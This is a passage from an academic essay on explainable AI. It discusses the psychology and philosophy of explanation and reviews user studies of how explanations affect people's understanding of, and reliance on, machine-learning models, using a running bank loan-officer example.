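Scientific practice shows that people can learn a lot from a false model, but not that a loan officer will learn much from a decision tree. Physicists who use an idealised model of a gas have years of training, colleagues who check their work, and experiments that reveal where the model fails. The loan officer has only a few minutes with each customer. Philosophers also tend to take their examples from science's successes. Many simple models must have misled their users, and a fair estimate of how well such models work would have to include them.

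Psychologists can study people who are more like the loan officer, but their participants are often students or online volunteers, who have nothing to lose if they misunderstand a zip or an imaginary disease.

### How people choose and judge explanations

Tim Miller brought much of this research to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

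Psychologists came to the idea of contrast partly through studying conversation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". This is close to van Fraassen's theory, but Hilton offers it as a description of what people do.

When people explain an event, they mention only one or two of its many causes, and they do not choose them at random. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008). Their participants read about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none when she needs to write down an important message. Participants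 tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did.

A loan officer might do the same. If the network refused an applicant because of his missed payments and low savings, and fixing either would have got him the loan, she would probably mention the missed payments, because they broke a rule. Her explanation would be true but less useful to him than one about his savings, since he can save more but can't undo the missed payments.

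People also favour simple explanations, sometimes too much. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease, $C$, would explain both symptoms, while two other diseases, $A$ and $B$, would explain one each. If the diseases occur independently, $A$ and $B$ together are the likelier diagnosis when

$$\Pr(A)\,\Pr(B) > \Pr(C)$$

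For example, if one alien in ten has $A$, one in ten has $B$ and one in a thousand has $C$, having both $A$ and $B$ is about ten times as likely as having $C$. Lombrozo told some participants how common the diseases were, and found that they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred two causes to one. A device that identifies a single input as the cause may therefore appeal to people even when two inputs mattered.

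Miller calls explanation social because one person transfers knowledge to another, usually in conversation. As Merhout and Inclezan summarise him, the explainer provides information, and the listener works out which cause best answers the question. The explainer should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation by saying what they believe to be true, saying as much as the listener needs and no more, staying relevant, and being clear.

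Merhout and Inclezan built these ideas into a program that explains nurses' work schedules. A scheduling program applies written policies and adds penalty points whenever a schedule breaks one. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three points. Understaffing a shift adds five points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds seven. When someone asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the explanation program checks for penalties in a schedule where she does not have it. The explanation might be that she is working days because any other shift would have gone against her stated preference.

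The method works well here because the scheduler's reasons are written down. The bank's network has no list of outcomes to avoid, so the developer would have to find the relevant contrasts by running the network on altered applications. The program also compares each assignment only with its absence, so it does not explain why a nurse got nights instead of evenings.

### Researchers who build for themselves

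Miller's complaint about "the inmates running the asylum", which Páez endorses, comes from a 2017 paper with Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg. They borrowed the phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed programs on programmers who build them for people like themselves. Miller and his colleagues supported the charge with what they called a light scan of the literature, which found little use of research from the social and behavioural sciences. The scan showed a gap in the papers they looked at but did not measure how badly the resulting explanations served users.

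How researchers use the psychology also matters, because the experiments on pens and alien diseases describe what people find natural, which is sometimes a mistake. A designer could use Lombrozo's result equally well to write one-cause explanations that customers will like or to decide where customers need a reminder that there was a second cause.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which reports twelve studies. In the first, graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood various devices, such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then did the following for some of the devices:

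1. They wrote a detailed, step-by-step account of how the device works, and rated their understanding again.
2. They answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating.
3. They read an expert's explanation and rated how much they had understood before reading it.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it again among undergraduates at Yale and at a less selective university.

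The size of the fall depended on the subject, so a general tendency to boast would not account for the result. The fall was large for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides, smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, and small or absent for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, and the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people seldom discover the gaps in what they know about devices because they rarely have to explain how they work. They also suggest that people can work a lot out while a device is in front of them, and mistake this for knowledge they already had. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones.

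If the same is true of AI models, a decision tree could make the problem worse. A loan officer who can see all of its parts may feel that she understands how the network works. Rozenblit and Keil did not study AI, so this needs its own test, but their method is easy to adapt. The bank could ask officers to rate their understanding, explain a refusal step by step, and then rate their understanding again.

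### Whether the feeling of understanding is worth anything

The philosopher J. D. Trout had reached a harsher conclusion in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He argues that the sense of understanding, the feeling that one understands something, often comes from two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. In a classic experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and some also read that it had ended in a particular way. These participants judged that outcome more probable than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

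Hindsight bias can easily affect how an applicant judges an explanation of a refused loan. Once he knows the decision, almost any list of his faults will seem to lead to it. Trout concludes that the quality of an explanation depends on its accuracy, and that the feeling of understanding is no guide to it.

De Regt replied in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004) that Trout had attacked the wrong target. He agreed that a feeling cannot show that an explanation is correct. But by understanding he meant the skill of using a theory, which scientists need in order to apply the theory to phenomena. This is a good defence of understanding, though Trout's criticism of the feeling still stands.

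Stephen Grimm's *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) also defends the feeling, arguing that it can be reliable if the person's background beliefs are accurate. An experienced mechanic who feels that she understands why an engine stalled is usually right, because her diagnosis fits with her many correct beliefs about engines. Rozenblit and Keil's results give Grimm some support, since people judged their knowledge of procedures and plots fairly well. Participants also noticed their ignorance as soon as they tried to write an explanation, so the feeling responded to evidence.

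But Grimm's condition often fails for opaque models. A loan officer may have accurate beliefs about borrowers but mistaken ones about the network, such as that it weighs debts as a careful lender would. An explanation that fits her ideas about lending will feel right whether or not it is true of the network, so the bank should not treat that feeling as evidence that she understands. The feeling may still be useful, since an explanation that feels wrong gives her a reason to look further.

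### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists who work with AI may have the same trouble. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024) that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more but understand less. They consider proposals to use AI to search and summarise papers, stand in for human participants, analyse data and review submissions.

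They describe three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because an AI tool predicts it well, which is a version of Rozenblit and Keil's illusion. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those their tools can test. They may also believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects the views of its makers and those found in its training data.

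The first illusion has some experimental support from outside AI. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows. Participants rated their understanding higher if they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they learned nothing about the explanation. The effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. A loan officer might feel that she understands the network better because she knows the developer works down the corridor.

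Messeri and Crockett's paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but later studies bear on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but research that used AI covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. This fits the worry about narrower exploration, though the comparison is observational, and scientists may take up AI because they already work on popular topics with plenty of data. The study also does not show that these scientists were under any illusion about how narrow their work had become.

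Daniela Fernandes and colleagues measured people's self-knowledge more directly in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026). They had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than an earlier population that took the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. The study tested performance on puzzles, so it is only indirect evidence about understanding, but it is evidence against the idea that technical knowledge protects people from overconfidence.

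### Kim's objection to Quine

All of these findings describe how people think. Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, argues that no such description can replace epistemology, because epistemology is about what people ought to believe. Its central concept is justification, and a justified belief is one that is reasonable to hold. Quine proposes to study how sensory stimulation causes beliefs, but Kim points out that causing a belief is different from justifying it. How stimulation causes beliefs will vary between species that process information differently, but how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on who is considering it. Kim concludes that an inquiry that gives up justification is no longer epistemology.

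In the bank's case, a psychologist might discover that 80% of loan officers who see a chart with a long bar for debts come to believe that paying off debts would reverse the refusal. The bank would then know what the chart causes officers to believe, but not whether the chart gives them a good reason to believe it.

Kim also argues that psychologists cannot avoid norms even when they only want to describe. To find out what someone believes, they have to interpret what she says, which requires assuming that she is broadly rational. Suppose an officer says that the applicant's debts lowered his score, and then that halving them would not help. She might be contradicting herself, or she might mean that halving them would not raise the score to 0.5. A researcher who chooses the second reading because it makes better sense of her has used a standard of good reasoning to describe her beliefs.

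Not everyone reads Quine as Kim does. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that he pursued normative questions in epistemology early and late in his career. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Naturalized Epistemology* favors a reading on which psychology constrains epistemology without replacing it. On this reading, psychologists measure how far people's theories go beyond their observations, and philosophers reject any standard of evidence that would leave our actual theories unsupported.

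Kim accepts that most later naturalists kept the concept of justification. Alvin Goldman, for example, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Psychologists can investigate whether a process is reliable, because that is a factual matter. On this view, an officer's belief about the network is justified if she formed it by reading the tree in a way that usually gives the right answer.

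This form of naturalism suits XAI well, because the standard of correctness does not have to come from psychology. Whether halving the applicant's debts would reverse the refusal is a fact about the network, which the developer can quickly check. The psychologist can find out what officers conclude from the chart and compare those conclusions with the developer's results to measure how often the chart leads officers to the truth. Kim's objection would be much more damaging to a researcher who only asked officers whether they found the chart convincing. But we cannot determine from the network or the officers' answers how reliable the chart needs to be, or which questions officers ought to get right.

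### Laudan's reply

The philosopher Larry Laudan tried to show that naturalists can have norms as well as descriptions. According to *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006), Laudan thought rules of scientific method only look like unconditional commands. "You ought to do $x$" is short for "if your goal is $y$, you ought to do $x$". For example, Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are invented only to save a theory from a failed prediction. Laudan rewrites this as advice to anyone who wants to develop very risky theories.

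A rule of this form makes a testable claim that doing $x$ is an effective way to achieve $y$. For example, if the bank wants loan officers to predict the network's verdicts, it ought to give them the tree with three questions instead of the one with sixty. To test this rule, the bank could assign 100 officers at random to each tree, ask all of them about the same twenty new applications, and compare their predictions with the network's. If the officers with the short tree did better, the bank would have a reason to use it. The "ought" would come from the bank's goal, and the experiment would provide evidence that the short tree helps achieve it.

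Laudan's critics doubt that every norm works this way. Resnik (1992), in *Are Methodological Rules Hypothetical Imperatives?*, discusses Gerald Doppelt's view that the most basic standards of method do not depend on a goal, though Resnik himself recommends dropping the distinction between rules that depend on a goal and rules that do not. Hookway, in *Naturalism and Rationality*, asks whether concepts such as knowledge and justification can be understood in terms of means and ends at all. The bank's experiment illustrates the difficulty. In running it, the bank assumes that random assignment makes the comparison fairer and that the results should change its view. It can test the value of random assignment, but only by using other standards of evidence, and eventually it has to rely on some standard it has not tested. Quine would compare this to rebuilding a boat at sea. That is an honest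 answer, but it will not satisfy someone who wants an independent justification.

### Where the ends come from

Since Laudan's rules depend on goals, he needs a way to evaluate goals too. He thinks theories, methods and aims can each provide grounds for revising the others, and that it is irrational to keep pursuing an aim one believes is unachievable. By this test, if no tree in an XAI project can both be short enough for every officer to follow and match the network on every application, the developer should stop trying to build one.

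Applying the test too strictly would be a mistake, however. A perfectly faithful short tree may be impossible, but a more faithful one is still worth having. The developer can keep the aim if she restates it as making the tree as faithful to the network as possible while keeping it short enough that her readers will work through it.

Harvey Siegel raised the deeper objection that observation can show that an aim is unachievable, but not that people ought to give it up. Freedman replies on Laudan's behalf that naturalists reject a priori methods, not values, and that they can discover by observation which values guide scientists. Thomas Kuhn similarly said that his account of how scientists behave was also an account of how they should behave, provided their concern is to improve scientific knowledge.

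Freedman accepts that this leads to a kind of relativism. If naturalists find their norms in the practice of a scientific community, the norms may hold only for that community and may change when its practice does. She does not think this makes criticism impossible, but the relativism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find norms for XAI in the practice of XAI researchers. If Miller is right that these researchers build explanations for themselves, a naturalist who took norms from their practice would recommend what he criticizes.

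A critic of the habit has to appeal to an end that the practice neglects, such as the applicant's interest in understanding why he was refused. Suppose the bank tests two letters, sending each to 400 refused applicants. The first is brief and sympathetic and mentions only the missed payments. The second also states how much debt the applicant would have to pay off to pass, and how to challenge the decision. Among recipients of the first letter, 20 complain and 40 get a loan within a year, compared with 60 and 100 among recipients of the second.

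If these differences are too large to be due to chance, the experiment settles two of Laudan's conditional rules. A bank that wants fewer complaints ought to send the first letter, and one that wants more refused applicants to qualify for a loan ought to send the second. A manager who believed that the sympathetic letter would do both was wrong, whatever her values.

The experiment does not settle which of the two the bank should want. More psychology would help a little. Interviews might show that most applicants care more about getting a loan than about the tone of a letter, or that the managers had never thought about the applicants' aims and change their minds when they do. But if the managers understand what applicants want and still prefer fewer complaints, they have not made a mistake about means. Someone who thinks they should send the second letter has to argue that a bank owes the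 people it turns down an explanation they can use. That argument would use the experiment's results to show how each letter disadvantages applicants, but it also needs a moral premise about how much those disadvantages should count against the bank's convenience.

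## Experiments on people who use explanations

XAI researchers have often not tested their explanations on users. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 62 articles in which 97% said that explanations meet a user need, but 41% did not test their explanations on users. In another survey, only 5% of 381 papers focused explicitly on evaluating XAI methods. Both surveys predate 2021. The experiments that do exist can seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things.

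### What a test can measure

If the bank wants to know whether its loan officers understand the network after a month of using the decision tree, it could give them any of five tests.

| What the test measures | Question for the loan officer | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Will the network approve this new applicant? | She may have said what she would decide herself |
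| Naming the decisive factor | Which fact led to this refusal? | She may not know how far that fact would have to change |
| Spotting errors | Which of these verdicts are mistakes? | She may know a lot about borrowers and little about the network |
| Deciding better | Which of these people should get a loan? | She may be copying a good network |
| Rating one's own understanding | How well do you understand the network, from 1 to 7? | She may be wrong |

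Predicting the output comes closest to the what-if inferences that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require. But if the network agrees with experienced lenders on 85% of applications, an experienced officer could ignore the tree and still predict about 85% of the network's verdicts. Researchers therefore have to include cases where the network does something a sensible person would not.

Better decisions are usually what a bank wants most, but they are poor evidence of understanding. Suppose there are two options, such as approving and refusing, and the network's advice is right with probability $p$. People follow the advice with probability $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong. The chance that they decide correctly is then

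$$A = pr + (1-p)(1-w)$$

An officer who learns to tell good advice from bad will raise $r$ and lower $w$, but a persuasive chart may raise both. If each rises by $d$, then $A$ rises by $(2p-1)d$. If the advice is right 80% of the time, a chart that makes officers follow it 10 percentage points more often will raise $A$ by 6 percentage points, even though they are no better at recognising a mistake. They will also follow more of the bad advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

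Ratings are easy to collect, and they show how people feel about a device, which may affect whether they use it. But Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, so researchers should not treat ratings as a measure of understanding without checking.

### Predicting what a model will do

Early experiments used models that people could read in full. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues gave inexperienced users models in the form of tables, trees and two kinds of rule, and compared the users' accuracy, speed and confidence. According to Lage, Chen and colleagues in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the models were for credit scoring, and users preferred the tables and were more accurate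 with them. This result ranks the formats but doesn't show why one is harder to read than another, so Lage and colleagues used only sets of if-then rules and varied what the rules contained.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed their checks. Participants used rules stating which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change that answer.

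Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time participants took to answer, while each extra line added only about one. Repeating the same conditions in several lines made no clear difference. Participants were also roughly 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions every time instead of defining a term once and reusing it. For example, the bank's rules could repeat "debts above 40% of income and a missed payment" instead of using the term "financially strained". A developer who introduces new terms to tidy up a set of rules may therefore make the rules slower to use.

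None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were at most a quarter of the odds of making a correct prediction. Philosophers often treat the ability to answer what-if questions as the mark of understanding, and these participants found such questions hard even when they could see the complete rules.

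In that experiment, participants had only the rules to understand. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps as a way to understand an opaque model, a network that labels the objects in photographs. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half also saw saliency maps for those 12.

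The maps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, which is less than one extra photograph in 14. Always answering "yes" would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants did not know this, but their lower score even with the maps shows how little they had learned about when the network responds.

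Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. They correctly predicted its output in 79.4% of cases where it correctly detected an animal, but in only 46.9% of cases where it detected one that was not there and 36.7% of cases where it missed one. These mistakes suggest that many participants may have looked for the animal themselves and assumed that the network would detect what they saw. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these types of cases.

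The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were ones a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. But a map of one horse doesn't show how much the network's score would fall if the legs were hidden in the next photograph. It also can't highlight contrast or brightness, which are properties of the whole image and may matter just as much.

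### Naming a reason without predicting the result

In the first of two experiments, van der Waa and colleagues found the same gap between knowing what matters and knowing what will happen. Their 45 participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group received rules, for example that the system had advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group received two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been correct. The third received no explanation.

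After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. The rules helped people name the factor, but neither type of explanation helped them predict the advice. Similarly, a loan officer might learn from the tree that debts usually decide a refusal, and name debts correctly in the next case, without knowing how much debt leads the network to refuse a loan.

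People who received rules also rated their understanding of the system higher. But across all participants, these ratings did not correlate with success at predicting the advice ($r = -0.007$). They correlated weakly with success at naming the factor ($r = 0.19$), though that correlation could easily be due to chance.

The experiment had 45 people in three groups, so it could have missed a modest improvement in prediction. Van der Waa and colleagues also suspect that the situations were so intuitive that people could guess the advice without an explanation. The result about ratings is harder to dismiss, because the rules raised people's confidence in their understanding whether or not they could predict the advice.

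### Visible models and missed mistakes

Rudin advises using readable models, which seem to avoid these problems because they need no separate device to explain them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use such models in four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. The model estimated the prices of New York apartments with a simple weighted sum, and only some participants could see the weights. In most of the experiments, the model also used two inputs for some people and eight for others. Everyone saw the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

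People predicted the model's estimates best when it had two visible weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People shown eight weights did worse than people shown none.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also predicted that people would rely more on the short, visible model than on the long, hidden one. Relying more on the model would have made sense for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants. But in the three experiments that tested this prediction, people followed both models about equally closely.

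One of these experiments used a measure called weight of advice. Participants first gave their own estimate $u_1$, then saw the model's estimate $m$, and then gave a final estimate $u_2$:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an estimate of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight was no higher for the short, visible model. It also made no difference whether the estimates came from a "model" or a "human expert".

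The experiments included apartments that the model priced badly. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added the full $350,000 for each bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected the estimate less than people who could not, although they might have been expected to notice the problem. The exception was the experiment in which people priced each apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the last experiment, some participants read a notice that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

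Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked what was odd about the apartment because they were busy with the weights. The notice's effect fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the notice specified exactly which facts to worry about. The bank could still use both remedies by asking loan officers to record their own view of an application before they see the score, and by having a program flag unusual applications.

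Visible weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who chose the unusual apartments by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail. They were experts looking for a fault and had plenty of time.

Ordinary users can also benefit when a fault is obvious enough. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. People trusted it less after they saw explanations of its predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the classifier was very simple and its bias was easy to see. A bank's network is more likely to have faults nobody planted, such as giving too much weight to long service at a factory that is about to close.

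### Following advice too readily

In their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 new participants an insulin adviser that was wrong in a third of cases. During practice, participants found out after each decision whether it had been correct, so they could learn when to distrust the system. They then made 30 more decisions, each after seeing the system's advice. All but one group also saw an explanation each time.

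Both types of explanation made people follow the advice more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. Persuasion alone could produce this result, as the formula for $A$ shows. If advice is right two thirds of the time, following it 15 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, improves decisions by only 5 points. A study of 45 people would probably not detect such a small gain. For the same reason, it can't rule out that the explanations also made people slightly better at recognising bad advice.

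Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lai and Tan tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of a model's predictions. People had to pick out deceptive online reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model, without showing its prediction, helped them slightly, and showing them the prediction helped much more. The highlighting also increased their trust in the model's predictions, even when the highlighted words were random.

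An explanation also has to be better than simpler information about the model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study in which people working with an AI system did better than the system alone. But explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve their performance compared with the system's confidence scores, which are the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. The comparison is fair because confidence scores take almost no effort to display. If the bank's officers decide just as well when they see only the 0.41, a chart beside it needs another justification, such as helping them answer the applicant's questions.

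Confidence scores don't help with some other tasks. In the experiment on cats and horses, showing half of the participants the network's scores for the example photographs did not significantly improve their predictions. A loan officer can use a score to see how confident the network is about one applicant, but not to predict how it would treat the next.

Experts may over-rely on explanations too. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues in which primary care doctors diagnosed balance disorders with the help of a computer system. Doctors who received fuller explanations relied on the system too much, although they knew it could be wrong. Lage and colleagues add that, in the same study, short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but also reduced trust. Which outcome is worse depends on how accurate the system is.

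### Ratings and language-model explanations

Much of the recent research still relies on what people say about themselves. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, started from 1,305 studies and kept 90. Sixty of these measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Combining the studies gives a better estimate of how much people say they trust a system that comes with explanations, but it does not show whether they trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

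*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested a multimodal language model's (one that can process images as well as text) explanations of explainable AI (XAI) charts. Users rated both their understanding of the AI system's decisions and their trust in the system higher when they had the explanations. Each additional point of understanding was associated with about 0.68 of a point more trust.

The study measured perceived understanding, as its title makes clear, and the ratings don't show that users could predict or correct the system. The link between the two ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people gave both, and someone who enjoyed reading the explanations might have given higher marks for everything. If the bank ran a similar study, it could add twenty what-if questions about the network and check whether the people whose ratings rose also answered more of them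 correctly.

*MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that generates several types of explanation, which 20 people tried in a small study. Over 90% responded positively when asked whether it had helped them trust the AI and satisfied their curiosity, although the paper's table of satisfaction ratings counts answers of neutral or better. Some participants still hesitated to use the system for decisions because they had doubts about how MetaExplainer itself worked, which was reasonable, since relying on an explanation also means relying on the system that produced it.

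### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports an attempt to teach some of what it had learned to four of the world's best grandmasters. The study tested their understanding by what they could do afterwards.

The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it, and they compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to check that the concept was new. The grandmasters then spent a fixed amount of time studying example positions for each concept, together with part of AlphaZero's search through possible continuations. All four performed better afterwards than before.

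This is impressive because grandmasters have little left to learn from ordinary instruction, and the study measured their play rather than their opinions. It also counts against Páez's early claim that surrogates are necessary, since the grandmasters learned from the network's own representations and examples. However, a study of four people cannot show how often such teaching works. Comparing players with their own earlier results also cannot separate the effect of learning the concepts from that of practising on similar positions.

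The grandmasters' better play is evidence that they learned something about chess. It is weaker evidence that they understood AlphaZero, because they might have used its ideas successfully without being able to predict its mistakes. A lender could likewise learn something about borrowers from the bank's network without understanding much about how the network works.

### Whether audience, task and device matter

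Pragmatic accounts predict that no explanatory device will be best for every person and every task. The evidence is clearest for tasks. In two experiments, a device helped people with one task but left the same people no better, or worse, at another. Rules in the insulin experiment helped people name the decisive factor but not predict the advice. In the other experiment, two visible weights helped people predict an apartment's estimated price but not correct the estimate.

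People's preferences can also depend on what they think a device is for. Van der Waa and colleagues mention research on spam filters in which users preferred a filter that worked from examples but wanted its decisions explained by rules. They also cite an experiment by Lim and colleagues, who found that rules stating why a system had done something helped people understand it more than rules stating why it had not done something else. This is awkward for van Fraassen and Miller, who think that people asking why have an alternative in mind. They could reply that rules of the first kind also answer a contrastive question, because the participants supplied the alternative themselves. But if every successful explanation counts as contrastive, designers can't use the theory to choose which kind to write.

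There is much less evidence about how audiences differ. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that experts and novices in Feng and Boyd-Graber's study of a trivia game trusted and used explanations differently. Few researchers have adapted explanations to such differences. Only 5 of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis of trust used explanations for different levels of expertise.

Lage and colleagues used the same kinds of rules for a low-risk decision about meals and a high-risk one about medicines. Of the 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one setting, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both. This suggests to them that there may be general principles for designing explanations. A pragmatist can accept such principles, because people share limits on memory and attention. But the participants were similar in both settings, so the study does not show that the same rules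 would suit a doctor and her patient.

The 2025 review cites a survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found that results for trust, usability, understanding and performance were often inconsistent. Results should vary if pragmatic accounts are right, but small samples and poor measures also make results vary. To support the accounts, researchers would have to show that a particular difference between audiences or tasks predicts how the results vary.

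The bank could test this with its short and long trees. Given the success rates calculated earlier, the long tree would lower officers' success rate by 19 percentage points (from 78% to 59%) and raise developers' by 11 (from 84% to 95%), a difference of 30 points between the two groups. If the short tree were better for both groups by about the same amount, its advantage would not depend on the audience, and the bank could give it to everyone.

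### Could a pragmatic account fail?

A defender of pragmatic accounts could explain away any disappointing result, such as saliency maps failing to help users, by saying that the device did not fit the audience or the task. But if fit is judged only by whether the device helped, the account makes no predictions.

Part of the difficulty comes from how pragmatists define understanding. Páez says that people understand a machine-learning system if they succeed in using it. By this definition, no experiment could show that someone understands a system but cannot use it successfully. Definitions are not meant to be refutable, but they can be unhelpful. This one would be unhelpful if success at one task did not predict success at another, because "understanding the system" would then not refer to any single achievement.

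The first insulin experiment used prediction and naming the decisive factor as two measures of the same understanding, but people who did well on one did not reliably do well on the other. The correlation was moderate among people given rules ($r = 0.49$), slightly negative among those given examples and close to zero among the rest. The groups were small, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. If larger studies found the same, researchers would do better to follow Speith and colleagues and report separate abilities.

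The claim that fit matters can be tested if someone states in advance what fit consists of. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not reinterpret them when people failed to follow the short, visible model more closely. A pragmatist could do the same for the bank by predicting, for instance, that officers with less than a year's experience will do better with the short tree and that officers with more than five years' experience will do better with the long one. If years of experience made no difference, she would have been wrong about what makes a tree suit an officer. If she tested knowledge, time and purpose in turn, and none of them affected which device worked best, she would also have reason to doubt the wider claim that fit depends on the audience and task.

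An experiment could also count against Páez's preference for surrogates over local devices. Researchers could give one group of officers a surrogate tree, give another group local explanations of fifty varied decisions, and ask both groups to predict new verdicts. The experiments on rules, saliency maps and apartment prices did not make this comparison, so they provide little evidence either way.

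### Invented tasks, paid strangers and short sessions

Most of these experiments used artificial tasks, such as recommending medicine to aliens, choosing doses of insulin that participants did not need, or pricing apartments they would never buy. Researchers have a good reason for this, because participants who know nothing about aliens have to rely on the explanation. But pragmatic accounts say that background knowledge, such as the ideas about debt that a loan officer brings to a decision tree, affects how well an explanation works. An experiment that removes this knowledge cannot measure its effect.

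Participants may also be unusual. Lage and colleagues excluded 533 of the 900 workers they recruited, and most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Many had probably clicked through to collect their payment, but some may have found the rules too hard, and designers most need to hear from those people. Payment can also distort the ratings. Workers in the alien experiments found the slower tasks less satisfying, and Lage and colleagues point out that workers who finished faster earned more per hour.

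Sessions in these experiments are usually short. Alqaraawi and colleagues kept theirs under 40 minutes to avoid tiring people, but they recommend studies that last days or weeks. Longer use can change people's opinions considerably. They describe a system by Springer and Whittaker that rated the emotion in people's writing and highlighted the words it relied on. Users liked it at first, but thought less of it once they realised that it ignored the wider context. Someone who tested it for ten minutes might have reported only the good impression. A loan officer who used the bank's tree for a year could similarly come to distrust it, or could learn to use it much better than a newcomer.

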